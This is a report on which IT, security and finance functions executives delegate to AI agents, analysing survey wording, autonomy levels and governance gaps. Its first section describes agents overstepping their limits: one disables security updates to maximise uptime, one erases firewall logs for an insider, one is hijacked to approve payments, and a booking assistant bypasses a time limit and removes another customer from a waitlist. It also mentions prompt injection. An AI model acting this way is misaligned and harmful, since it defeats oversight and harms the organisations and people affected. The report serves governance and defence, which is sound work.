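# Delegating IT, security and finance to AI systems: what executives are willing to hand over, and what oversight remains

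## What does it mean to hand a business function to an AI system?

Businesses have let software act for them for decades. Payroll programs calculate wages and monitoring tools restart crashed servers, following rules that people wrote in advance. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, companies have begun to give such work to AI systems that plan their own steps. Delegation means giving an AI system the authority to decide or act, rather than using it for drafts or advice. The stakes are highest in core functions, which are those whose failure threatens the whole organisation. IT, cybersecurity and finance are the main examples.

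### From generating text to taking action

Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or code using patterns it learned from large datasets. The best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots. A person reads the output and decides whether to act on it.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of several steps. If a supplier complains about a late payment, a chatbot can draft an apology. An agent with the right connections can also look up the invoice, find it in a queue, release the money and send the apology. Developers build an agent by connecting an LLM to tools, outside data, a memory and a planning procedure. Given a goal, the agent picks a step, calls a tool and uses the result to pick the next step. Some agents also create further agents for parts of the job. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian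 Signals Directorate, 2026), guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives minimising a server's downtime as an example of a goal. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced the guidance on 1 May 2026. People still set the goals, constraints and permissions, as a companion publication notes (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), but the agent chooses each step.

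Vendors and managers use the word "agent" loosely. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), complains that firms now attach the label "agentic" to old rules-based workflows with little real autonomy. He reserves the label for systems that choose their own methods and tools and judge when they need a person's input. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a much stricter scale on which only fully autonomous AI counts as an "agent", though most systems called agents are not fully autonomous. A manager who tells a pollster that the company "uses agents" may therefore mean anything from a scripted workflow to an unsupervised system.

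Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) point out in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* that handing over a whole task also differs from taking advice, because the system may plan and carry out the actions as well. They asked 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work tasks and concluded that delegation involves who executes, how closely person and machine collaborate, who leads and who holds final authority. Many respondents were happy for an AI to do most of a task if they kept the final say. They were ordinary users, not executives, so their answers about everyday tasks are a poor guide to running a business function, but the distinction between execution and authority still applies well. Some companies don't delegate even execution. *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), based on research by its publisher, the payments outlet PYMNTS, reports that every wholesale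 firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to look-up access, so an agent could retrieve a record but not carry out a transaction.

### What IT, security and finance departments do

IT operations staff keep an organisation's computers, networks and applications running. They create and close user accounts, install software updates, make backups, answer requests for help and repair outages. Cybersecurity staff defend the same systems. Many of them work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks, investigates alerts and responds, for instance by locking an account or disconnecting an infected laptop from the network. A finance department pays suppliers and staff, collects what customers owe, checks the books against the bank statements, forecasts cash and closes the accounts every month.

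Much of this work is as routine as drafting marketing copy, but IT, security and finance staff have privileged access, meaning rights to change systems, accounts, data or payments that ordinary users lack. An agent that does their work needs some of the same rights. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the danger with an invented company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's permissions. The attacker then alters contracts and approves payments using the agent's identity, so the logs look normal.

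Mistakes in these departments also spread. A faulty update can reach every laptop in the company within an hour, and one wrong account number in a supplier's record misdirects every later payment to that supplier. This kind of harm doesn't require an attacker. The six agencies describe an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates because they require restarts. The agent meets the goal its owners set, but the servers it manages become easier to attack.

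Some actions are irreversible. A technician can restore a bad configuration from a backup, but a deleted record with no copy is gone, and a settled bank transfer usually comes back only if the recipient or the recipient's bank cooperates. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs updates has write access across the file system. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. It does both, erasing the evidence of whatever the insider was hiding. Attackers can also reach an agent indirectly through prompt injection, in which the system reads planted text and treats it as an instruction. In a much smaller real case from August 2026, an AI assistant tasked with reserving gym classes got round the booking system's time limit and took another customer off a waiting list, according to the Australian Signals Directorate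 (2026), which cited a report by ABC News. The user had not explicitly approved that, and the assistant could not undo it.

Segregation of duties is an old defence in finance against fraud and error. Under this rule, no single person or system may both start and approve a sensitive action. For example, the clerk who enters a new supplier cannot also release money to it. An agent that handles supplier payments from end to end breaks the rule unless its designers split the work, which is why the six agencies recommend separate agent roles with clear boundaries between them. Two agents built on the same model would formally satisfy the rule, but a forged invoice that gets past one may well get past the other.

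### One invoice at four levels of autonomy

Engineers sorted automation into levels long before LLMs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Mills applied the same five levels to retail finance.

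An autonomy level defines how far an AI system may go before a person must approve. Four levels are enough for a company deciding what to delegate. At the first, the system only suggests actions. At the second, human approval, a person must agree before an action takes effect. At the third, human monitoring, the system acts without waiting for consent, but a person watches and can intervene. At the fourth, the system acts alone.

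Suppose a supplier sends an £18,400 invoice for forty laptops. Someone must match it to the purchase order and the delivery note, someone must approve it, and someone must release the money.

| Level | What the AI system does | Who decides to pay | Who could stop the payment | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Compares the invoice with the order and recommends payment | A clerk and a manager | Either of them, by doing nothing | Their entries in the accounting system; the AI's advice only if someone saves it |
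| Act after approval | Matches the invoice, prepares the payment and holds it | The manager who approves it | The manager, by refusing | The agent's log, with a name and a time beside the approval |
| Act under monitoring | Matches, approves and pays within set limits while staff watch a live queue | The agent, within those limits | A watcher with the right to intervene, until the money leaves | The agent's log, any alerts and any intervention; no human approval of this payment |
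| Act alone | Matches, approves and pays with nobody watching | The agent, within limits that people set earlier | Nobody in time, unless someone happens to have switched off the whole agent | The agent's log and the bank statement, which a person may first read weeks later |

Requiring a manager's approval is less safe than it looks, because the manager usually sees a summary the agent wrote. If the agent misreads 14 laptops on a delivery note as 40, the manager approves a payment based on the wrong number. Feng and colleagues worry that users at this stage drift into rubber-stamping, which is related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

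Monitoring can prevent a bad payment only if someone has time to stop it before the money leaves. If payments go out in a batch at four in the afternoon, the person monitoring them has until four to intervene, but instant payments can only be reviewed afterwards. A company can therefore gain a good deal of control by making the agent's payments wait a few hours. Once the agent acts alone, the remaining control is crude. At the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch, which would also halt payments to every other supplier.

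In practice, companies assign a level to an action more often than to a whole system. The same agent may pay bills under £1,000 unaided and hold larger ones for a signature. Mills expects retail finance to go this way, with more automation for routine, easily reversed tasks and stronger controls where the sum is large or the outcome matters to a customer.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from the model's capability, so a more capable model need not sit at a higher level of autonomy. They also separate autonomy from the range of actions open to the agent. An agent that reads invoices all night without supervision has a lot of autonomy but very little power. If an agent holds the bank credentials but asks permission each time it acts, it has little autonomy but is a more attractive target for a thief because it has more power.

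### The governance gap

The governance gap is the difference between how much authority AI systems hold in an organisation and how well the organisation can see, limit, stop and answer for what they do. The gap has six parts, and an organisation can be strong in some and very weak in others.

A company has to know which AI systems are in use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to keep a registry of agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running and refuse access to any that are not listed. A registry will not include shadow AI, the AI tools that staff use without the organisation's approval or knowledge, such as a personal chatbot account into which a clerk pastes supplier invoices. The company also has to limit what the systems it knows about can access. The agencies want each agent to have only the rights its task requires, with short-lived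 credentials for sensitive actions. An invoice agent, for example, needs to read orders and propose payments but not to edit suppliers' bank details.

Agents are hard to monitor because they can work faster than people can follow, and their logs are long and repetitive. A company may store a complete record of what its invoice agent did and still have nobody who could find a bad payment in it. Stopping an agent requires a way to interrupt it, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentioned in July alongside live monitoring and alerts. It also requires someone on duty who knows how to interrupt the agent and has permission to do so.

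Repairing an agent does not reverse its actions. Engineers can roll a misbehaving agent back to an earlier version so that it matches invoices properly again, but the £18,400 will still be in the wrong account. Last, someone has to answer for the result. The six agencies describe a case in which several agents, each doing a narrow share of the work, jointly approve a payment, and a mistake emerges from their combined actions. Because the logs are scattered among the agents, investigators struggle to establish which component or design choice caused it. Unless the company has named the person responsible beforehand, everyone involved can blame someone else.

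Because the gap is a difference, a small firm with limited controls and read-only agents may have almost no gap, while a bank with a large risk department can create a wide one in an afternoon by giving its agents payment rights. Written policies are a poor measure of the gap. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a survey of AI in UK financial firms that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 94% had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about the same share reported periodic reviews of their systems.

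### Willingness, trust and delegation in place

Surveys of executives tend to conflate willingness to delegate, trust and actual delegation, which can vary independently. Willingness is what leaders say they would hand over, the subject of a much-cited 2023 survey by the security company Kaspersky. Trust is the belief that the system would do the work properly. Actual delegation is what the company's systems are permitted to do today without human approval, which the executive answering the survey may not know. For example, a wary finance director's department may already have an agent that arrived with a software upgrade, while an enthusiastic executive may have handed over nothing.

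In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders worldwide, with sponsorship from Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *HBR*, an article for Fortune, that 72% thought the benefits of agentic AI outweighed the risks. Only 6% fully trusted agents to run core processes autonomously, while 43% trusted them with limited or routine operational tasks only. About 9% had fully deployed agentic AI. These results could be reported as either a rush to adopt agents or a lack of progress. The 9% figure doesn't show how much work companies have delegated, since a fully deployed agent may still need approval at every step.

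Wording also affects surveys of what firms have already delegated. DIGIT reports that in the Bank of England and FCA survey, 80% of firms used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had broadly autonomous agents. Firms could evidently report more than one kind. CIO Dive, a trade news site, cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, in which 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. The samples differ, but differences in what "autonomy" means probably explain much of the gap between 2% and 93%. If the word covers executing actions within predefined rules, the British figure is at least 46%.

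The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) also gives a figure of 2% for full autonomy, but as a share of AI use cases, not of firms, so the two numbers do not show that autonomy stayed the same over two years. The regulators got a clearer answer in 2026 by asking about particular actions. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting their plans for the coming year.

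## Which functions do executives say they would hand over?

### A quarter of European executives in 2023

In a Kaspersky survey from autumn 2023, 24% of C-suite executives (a company's chief officers) leaned towards automating IT and cybersecurity with generative AI, which in most offices still meant a chatbot at the time. Kaspersky questioned 1,863 executives in the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Romania and Spain between 25 September and 2 October, according to ITPro's *80% of C-suites aren't acting on worries*. Of these executives, 95% believed their staff already used tools such as ChatGPT and 59% were seriously worried about leaks of confidential data, but only 22% had discussed rules for using the technology.

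It is hard to tell how strongly these executives favoured automation, because each outlet worded the 24% finding differently. ITPro called them "eager" to automate their IT and security teams, under a subheading about a willingness to use AI "in place of employees". Business Chief's *Are C-suite executives becoming uneasy about GenAI?* described them only as "inclined" to automate the two departments. Computer Weekly's *Boardrooms losing control in generative AI takeover, says Kaspersky* reported that IT and security were the functions that 24% felt "most inclined" to automate, which sounds like a ranking. An executive can rank IT first among departments to automate without planning to automate any of them. None of these articles includes the survey question. A year later, Kaspersky's *Enterprise cybersecurity and increasing threats in the era of AI* (2024) still varied the wording on a single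 page, describing IT and cybersecurity as "departments they are inclined to automate" and as "prime candidates for automation".

The word "delegation" came from David Emm, Kaspersky's principal security researcher, who said almost a quarter of bosses were "considering the delegation of some of their most important functions to AI". He recast an inclination to automate as active consideration of handing over authority, and replaced IT and security with a much vaguer phrase that readers can apply to any function they think important. Computer Weekly and Business Chief both printed the remark immediately after the 24% figure, where it reads like a finding. By 20 November Emm had become more careful. In a second release about the research, Kaspersky (2023) quoted his advice to managers "if there's a desire to delegate critical activities" to generative AI.

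Kaspersky's 2024 report, its November release and the press accounts give no percentage for executives who would automate finance, so the survey is not evidence that leaders would hand finance to AI. Finance was one of the examples in another of Emm's remarks. He warned in Computer Weekly that the longer generative AI tools operate unchecked, the harder it will be to secure functions "such as HR, finance, marketing or even IT". He was talking about shadow AI, not about executives delegating finance. Vassilis Vlachos, who manages Kaspersky's sales channel in Greece and Cyprus, gives nearly the same warning in Naftemporiki's *Kaspersky research*, and Cesare D'Angelo, the company's general manager for Italy, gave a version to LineaEDP, an Italian trade publication.

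Two more figures are easy to misread. ITPro reported that 25% of the executives suspected IT staff of already using generative AI. That figure reflects suspicions about undisclosed use and is unrelated to the 24%. The two outlets also described a 53% figure differently. Computer Weekly reported it as the share of leaders who said generative AI was "driving" certain lines of business, while ITPro reported it as the share who suspected the technology was secretly replacing whole tasks.

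Responses also varied between the countries in the European average. In Italy, 29% favoured automating IT and cybersecurity, but only 16% planned to use generative AI to replace staff, LineaEDP reported. At least 13% of Italian respondents therefore favoured automating these functions without planning to replace staff, which is hard to reconcile with ITPro's description of AI "in place of employees". The share who had discussed rules was 28% in Italy and 19% in Spain, according to Newsbook (2024).

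It is unclear how much thought lay behind the 24%. Of the executives surveyed, 91% wanted to understand better how generative AI works, and 26% compared it to short-lived fads. Kaspersky's 2024 report also cited an earlier Kaspersky study in which 38% of senior executives found terms such as malware, phishing and ransomware confusing. The views of executives who don't understand these terms are a poor guide to which parts of a security department an AI system could run.

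### Core processes and routine tasks in 2025

By 2025 pollsters had begun to ask about agents, and the better polls described the work agents would do. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *From the Edge to the Core* presents the full results of the July 2025 survey in which respondents chose the statement that best described their organisation's trust in agentic AI. Only 6% chose full trust with "core end-to-end business processes". That statement gave two examples: source-to-pay, which runs from finding a supplier to making the final payment, and hire-to-retire, which covers an employee's whole career with the company. Another 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% trusted them for supervised uses or for complex processes outside the core. The rest either did not trust agents for business operations (8%) or did not know (4%).

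Full trust is a demanding standard. A company could let an agent match the £18,400 laptop invoice from the previous section, prepare the payment and release the money with nobody watching, and its finance director could still honestly decline to choose the first statement, because source-to-pay also includes choosing the supplier. The two middle statements overlap. A firm whose agent resets passwords alone and prepares invoices under supervision fits both, but each respondent could pick only one. The gap between 43% and 39% therefore means very little, though the gap between either figure and 6% is much more informative.

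Journalists also exaggerated these results, though less than they did Kaspersky's. Lichtenberg's article reported 6% of respondents as 6% of companies. Tech Brew's *Businesses still don't fully trust AI agents* (2025) described the respondents as "tech leaders", but only 10% worked in IT. They were members of the magazine's audience who had some say in their organisation's technology decisions, and about a third were board members or executive managers. All came from organisations that had at least considered agentic AI, so the share of all companies that fully trust agents with core processes is probably below 6%.

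### IT and security

Leaders in the Harvard survey most often named IT as a department where agents would have their greatest impact (56%), followed by operations (55%), with marketing at 32%. Two of the organisations that Harvard Business Review Analytic Services interviewed had started with IT support. Amplitude, a software company in San Francisco, gave its IT agent seven simple, low-impact jobs, such as adding new users to online teams, that together made up 40% of its support tickets. Gonzaga University in Washington state planned to extend its agent from IT support to requests about facilities and recruitment. Kim Huffman, chief information officer of the software company Workiva, looks first for processes that her company has already automated, since a process that is hard to automate by ordinary means is also hard to give to an agent.

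Adding users to a team is a much narrower task than automating the IT department. An agent needs some privileged access to accounts to do it, but an administrator can undo a mistake in a minute. A manager's approval of such an agent doesn't show whether they would let it reconfigure the company's network.

For *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), the IBM Institute for Business Value and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 CEOs in 21 industries between February and April 2026. On average, the CEOs said that AI makes 25% of operational decisions without human intervention, and they expected this share to reach 48% by 2030. IBM's examples include detecting and repairing faults in computer systems, updating prices, allocating stock and rerouting shipments.

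Those percentages are estimates of something that hardly any company counts. If a retailer's software reprices 10,000 products overnight, it has made either one decision or 10,000, and the choice could swing the company's percentage from almost nothing to almost everything. The 2030 forecast deserves an extra discount because CEOs have a poor record here, as IBM itself points out. In 2024 nearly half of them expected advanced AI to be mainly a source of growth by 2026. When 2026 came, 10% said that it was. (IBM had meanwhile changed its definition of advanced AI from generative to agentic, so some of the shortfall may come from the definition.)

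Security is harder to isolate because pollsters usually group it with IT. PwC surveyed 308 American executives between 22 and 28 April 2025. Among companies already using agents, 53% were using them in IT and cybersecurity or planned to within six months. PwC Ireland's *PwC's AI Agent Survey* (2025) repeated the survey in Ireland and compared its result of 29% with the American 53%, describing both as companies using agents "for cyber defence". However, the printed question covered all of IT and cybersecurity and included plans as well as current use, so a firm that only planned to use an agent for password resets would also be counted. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026) also groups cybersecurity with IT operations, and 47% of the financial firms that use agents had assigned them to this category. Its examples are threat detection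 and system monitoring, which an agent can do without the power to change anything.

Surveys that asked about security alone asked about tools. Sophos (2025), another security vendor, surveyed 400 IT leaders and found that 65% had adopted generative AI capabilities, while 89% worried that flaws in generative AI security tools could put their organisation at risk. These answers are compatible, because an analyst can read an AI summary of alerts and still refuse to let the system act on them. PwC Ireland also cites a global PwC survey in which 35% of organisations were prioritising agentic AI as a security capability over the following twelve months.

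None of these organisations published answers about the actions that make security work risky to delegate, such as locking a director's account or disconnecting a server during the working day. Executives may be quite willing to let an AI system do those things, but the available evidence, including the 24% figure from 2023, doesn't show whether they are.

### Finance

The evidence on finance is better because PwC asked about specific tasks. Of its American respondents, 38% trusted agents with data analysis, 35% with performance improvement and 31% with daily collaboration with human colleagues. Fewer trusted them to interact with employees autonomously (22%) or handle financial transactions (20%). PwC Ireland describes these American figures as the shares who "highly trust" agents. If so, some of the other 80% may moderately trust an agent with financial transactions, and the 20% figure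 would understate how many would accept one under supervision.

Trust was much lower in Ireland. None of PwC Ireland's respondents highly trusted agents with financial transactions, 4% trusted them to act autonomously with customers (25% in the United States) and 7% trusted them to analyse data. However, The Irish Times' *Irish business lag US on adoption of next gen AI, survey says* (2025) reported that 7% had high trust in agents for activities such as financial transactions. The newspaper seems to have applied PwC Ireland's overall figure, 7% with high trust across many activities, to financial transactions.

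KPMG (2026), another large accounting firm, reports that over three-quarters of organisations use AI in financial planning, reporting and commercial analysis, and that 71% say its returns in finance meet or exceed their expectations. All three activities produce something for a person to read, unlike moving money or changing the books. In Mayfield's *The Agentic Enterprise in 2026* (2026), a survey by a venture capital firm, Chris Fallon, chief information officer of the restaurant chain Wingstop, said ChatGPT was great for productivity but "not yet ready to post GL transactions", meaning entries in the general ledger, the master record of a company's accounts, or to process refunds safely. He said this before the model releases of 2026, so his judgement of the technology may have changed. His distinction between gathering information and posting entries closely matches PwC's figures.

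Financial firms also use agents more for customer service and administration than for underwriting and trading. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 340 professionals in the sector between 15 January and 1 March 2026. Among firms that use agents, 63% have them in customer service, 44% in back-office administration and 41% in fraud detection and checks for money laundering. Only 22% use them in credit underwriting and risk analysis, and 20% in trading and investment management. These figures don't measure how much authority the agents have, since an agent in underwriting may only collect an applicant's documents.

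The Alliance asked separately about authority. CIO Dive reported its finding that 93% of financial firms with agents give them autonomy, but well over half of those firms keep a person closely involved. Of all the firms using agents, 55% allow "limited autonomy", in which the AI performs tasks under active human oversight. Another 33% let agents act independently in low-risk situations within set limits, and 5% let them act independently even in critical matters. The remaining 7% allow no autonomy.

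The share shrinks again when firms without agents are included. Only 62% of respondents said their organisation uses agents, and the Alliance defined agents broadly enough to include simple task bots. Multiplying that 62% by the 38% with conditional or high autonomy gives about 24% of all firms surveyed. The figure for high autonomy alone is about 3%, close to the 2% of British firms with broadly autonomous agents in the Bank of England and FCA survey.

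Among the Alliance's respondents, 85% expect consumers to use agents that initiate and execute transactions without the consumer's involvement in real time, and 65% think this will require a new way of authorising payments. But a banker who confidently predicts that customers will use such agents could still refuse to let one handle the bank's own treasury.

IBM encourages CEOs to expand AI's authority, but advises against letting agents make sensitive legal judgements or decide on regulatory filings and material disclosures (announcements that could affect investors' decisions). Finance chiefs are responsible for much of that work. Capgemini, a consulting firm, found that 83% of financial services firms in Japan, 78% in Singapore and 69% in Australia plan to keep human oversight at critical points of action.

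### The surveys side by side

Few of the figures answer the same question, as the wording column makes plain.

| Pollster and sponsor | Sample | Date | Wording, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 1,863 C-suite executives in eight European countries | 25 September to 2 October 2023 | Inclined to automate IT and cybersecurity with generative AI | 24% |
| Sophos | 400 IT leaders | Published January 2025 | Have adopted generative AI; worry about flaws in AI security tools | 65%; 89% |
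| PwC | 308 American executives, 54% of them directors | 22 to 28 April 2025 | Trust agents with data analysis; with financial transactions | 38%; 20% |
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, for Workato and Amazon Web Services | 603 readers with a say in technology decisions | July 2025 | Fully trust agents with core processes; trust them with limited or routine tasks only | 6%; 43% |
| PwC Ireland | Irish business leaders | Published November 2025 | Highly trust agents to analyse data; to conduct financial transactions | 7%; 0% |
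| Mayfield | 266 technology chiefs from its own network | Published January 2026 | Have agents in production | 42% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Anjuna | 340 professionals in financial services | 15 January to 1 March 2026 | Autonomy at firms that use agents: none; limited; conditional; high | 7%; 55%; 33%; 5% |
| IBM Institute for Business Value, with Oxford Economics | 2,000 CEOs | February to April 2026 | Operational decisions AI makes without people, now; by 2030 | 25%; 48% |
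| KPMG | Organisations' finance functions | Published June 2026 | Use AI in planning, reporting and analysis | Over 75% |

These surveys don't show how much authority security or finance chiefs would personally give up. Mayfield's sample mixes security chiefs with other technology heads, and KPMG's finance figures cover AI use.

### What moves the numbers

Pollsters like to advertise large samples, but sample size is the least of the problems here. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error on a share *p* from *n* people is roughly

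1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.24 and *n* = 1,863, the margin of error is about 0.019, or two percentage points. The margin is also about two points for the Harvard survey's 6%, and between four and five points for PwC's 20%. If chance were the only source of error, all of these figures would be precise enough for a board to use.

The Next Web's *75% of C-suite leaders say agentic AI lives up to the hype* covers a very small poll, of 29 executives at a conference organiser's event in April 2026, and warns that a single answer moves a percentage by three points. With 29 answers, the margin of error on 75% would be about 16 points. The real margin is wider, because fewer than 29 people must have answered the hype question. Its results were 50%, 25% and 25%, which is impossible with 29 answers.

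The formula also assumes that everyone in the population had the same chance of being selected, and few of these samples come close to that. Mayfield drew its 266 technology chiefs from an 8,000-member network that it runs. The Cloud Security Alliance recruited through its membership, partner organisations and industry events, and it asks readers to treat the results as directional.

Changing the wording of a survey question affects the answers much more than chance does. In PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026*, 85% of American respondents have confidence in agents for "at least one task" in their daily work, while PwC's earlier figure for financial transactions was 20%. The two samples differ, but the 65-point gap is mostly because "at least one task" includes tasks as minor as booking meeting rooms.

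IBM's claim that attitudes have changed has the same weakness. IBM reports that 62% of CEOs in 2025 considered generative AI too risky for their core business functions, and that 64% in 2026 were comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input. It calls this "a significant mindset shift". But a CEO who uses AI-generated input still makes the decision, so a cautious CEO could agree with both statements. Nobody can say how far willingness to delegate has grown since 2023 without a survey question repeated in the same words to similar people.

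The choice of respondents affects the results about as much. PwC's American and Irish results differ by 31 points on data analysis and 20 on financial transactions. National caution and experience may each explain part of the gap, since 52% of the American respondents reported broad adoption of agents, compared with 9% of the Irish. In the Harvard survey, 47% of respondents from the organisations best prepared for agents strongly agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks, compared with 11% from the least prepared. A survey limited to companies that already use AI will mostly reach enthusiastic respondents.

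Seniority probably matters too, but these surveys are poorly designed for measuring it. IBM surveyed CEOs, while most of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents were managers or staff, and only 12% were C-level executives. PwC's summary refers to "senior executives", but more than half of its sample were directors, who rank below vice-president. An enthusiastic CEO and a wary security manager may disagree because of their jobs or because they were asked different questions. None of these surveys compared answers from chief executives, technical heads and staff to the same question. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 11% of respondents were also unsure whether their own organisation used agents, even though they work in cloud, security, compliance or risk.

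Sponsors shape surveys mainly by choosing the questions and the headline. Workato sells software that connects a company's systems, which it calls enterprise orchestration. In its foreword to the Harvard report, Workato cites the 6% as evidence of a "profound trust gap" and recommends orchestration to close it. Anjuna sells confidential computing, which protects data and software while they are in use. It commissioned the survey in Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which proposes confidential computing more than once. PwC, which sells a system for coordinating agents, lists cybersecurity and cost among the obstacles its respondents named most often, but dismisses them as mostly "safe excuses". Kaspersky recommends its own protection products in the report that repeats the 24%.

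None of this makes the percentages false. Vendors of controls benefit from alarm and vendors of agents from enthusiasm, while Workato benefits from both. The low trust figures deserve somewhat more credit when they come from firms that want customers to adopt agents, such as PwC, which presumably would have preferred to publish a figure higher than 20%.

### The tasks leaders hold back

Comparisons within a single survey are safer than comparisons between surveys, because the respondents are the same and the questions usually take the same form. These comparisons consistently show more caution about consequential tasks and greater autonomy. American executives trusted agents most with analysing data, less with acting autonomously towards customers and least with financial transactions. Irish executives reported far less trust in all three, but ranked them in the same order. Respondents to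 the Harvard survey were roughly seven times as likely to limit agents to routine tasks as to trust them fully with core processes. Financial firms that use agents most often allow them limited autonomy, less often conditional autonomy, and seldom high autonomy.

The type of task predicts executives' willingness to delegate better than the department does. Executives will let an AI system analyse, draft, sort tickets and make small, easily reversible changes. They are reluctant to let it move money or run a core process from end to end. They appear most willing to delegate IT work largely because the help desk has so many small, reversible jobs. Some of their apparent willingness to delegate security work comes from security being grouped with IT.

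A department can also adopt agents before its leaders trust them with its most sensitive work. In PwC's Irish survey, 38% of respondents said their company was using agents in finance and accounting or planned to within six months, but none of them highly trusted an agent to conduct a financial transaction.

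## How much have companies actually handed over?

Financial regulators don't sell AI agents, so they are well placed to find out what companies let AI systems do. The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed British financial firms about AI four times since 2019, most recently in 2026. AI developers can also check their own logs, which record what agents did rather than what managers remember or believe.

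### What the regulators counted

Firms volunteered for the survey, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, a notice from the law firm Burges Salmon. DIGIT reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other providers replied, but only the 105 that completed the full version answered the detailed questions about agents. The regulators say the results are evidence about those firms, not the whole sector. Firms also reported on themselves. A bank that has lost track of its agents is unlikely to volunteer, and if it does, its answers will leave those agents out.

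Of the 105 firms, 80% used agents, and another 14% planned to introduce them within a year. Decision support was also reported by 80%, so practically every firm with agents used some of them for advice. Fewer firms had agents that execute actions within predefined rules (46%) or that need approval for certain actions (22%). A firm could report both, so the share with an agent that acts was between 46% and about 70%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. That means more than half of the firms with agents let them do more than advise.

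Just two firms, or 2% of respondents, had broadly autonomous agents, which can start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. One more such firm would have raised the figure to 3%.

The share of firms whose agents take some actions without approval is probably much higher than 2%, because the 46% would include an agent that resets passwords all night under fixed rules without human approval.

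### Back offices before trading floors

Firms most often deploy agents for coding and office productivity. Only 16% use them for automated customer communications, and 34% either do so already or plan to in the coming year. As the first section noted, at most 9% expect to let agents trade or make payments.

The survey's breakdown by business area covers all AI systems, not only agents. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that operations and IT account for about 31% of these systems, and no other area exceeds 11%. IT is therefore the core function where financial firms have installed the most AI, which fits the preferences executives gave pollsters. In the 2024 edition, the Bank of England found that 37% of firms used AI for cybersecurity and 33% for fraud detection, but those figures don't separate detecting a threat from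 acting on it, which makes it harder to tell how much security work firms have delegated.

Some of the largest trading firms don't let AI decide trades. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report, lists JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among them. Conventional trading algorithms have executed orders for decades under rules that people wrote in advance, and a bank can use those heavily and still truthfully report that no AI agent trades for it. The Bank of England warned in November that agents reacting to similar information could amplify market swings, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Since these large firms don't let agents decide trades, that warning is mostly about a future risk.

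Percentages of firms also don't show how unevenly AI is spread. A building society with three AI systems counts as much as a bank with hundreds. Almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer systems, while the ten heaviest users had 43% of the total. The 2% would mean something quite different if it included one of those ten.

### What changed after 2024

The 2024 edition received 118 responses, 50 of them from UK banks. It counted "use cases", whereas DIGIT and Wraight give the 2026 results in "AI systems". These can differ, since one general-purpose assistant can have a dozen uses.

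| Measure | 2024 | 2026 | Can the figures be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% | Roughly; the respondents and the scope of the survey changed |
| Share of AI in operations and IT | 22% of use cases | 31% of systems | With care |
| Share from third parties | 33% of use cases | 39% of systems | With care |
| Share that firms rate highly material | 16% of use cases | 7% of systems | With care |
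| Highly material AI from third parties | 35% | 53% | With care |
| Greatest autonomy | 2% of use cases | 2% of firms | No |

The figures in the last row can't be read as a trend, because one counts uses and the other counts firms, and because the two editions describe different technologies. In 2024 the most common type of model, at 32% of use cases, was gradient boosting, a statistical method that combines many small decision trees to make a prediction. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up 17%. By 2026 generative AI accounted for 56% of systems. A fully autonomous use case in 2024 could have been a fraud model that blocks a card payment when a score passes a threshold, with nobody checking. That model makes only one kind of decision, while a broadly autonomous agent in 2026 can choose among many actions.

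Wraight notes that the number of highly material systems rose even though their share fell from 16% to 7%, so the lower share doesn't mean that firms are pulling back. "Materiality" is a firm's own rating of a system's impact, based on factors such as the number of customers affected and the possible effect on the firm's finances. For the number to rise while the share fell this much, the total number of systems must have grown by a factor of more than 16/7, or about 2.3. Part of that growth comes from the larger number of respondents and perhaps from the change of unit. Even so, nearly all of the additional systems must be ones that firms consider less important, and firms have added highly material ones only slowly.

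### Buying a system also delegates to its vendor

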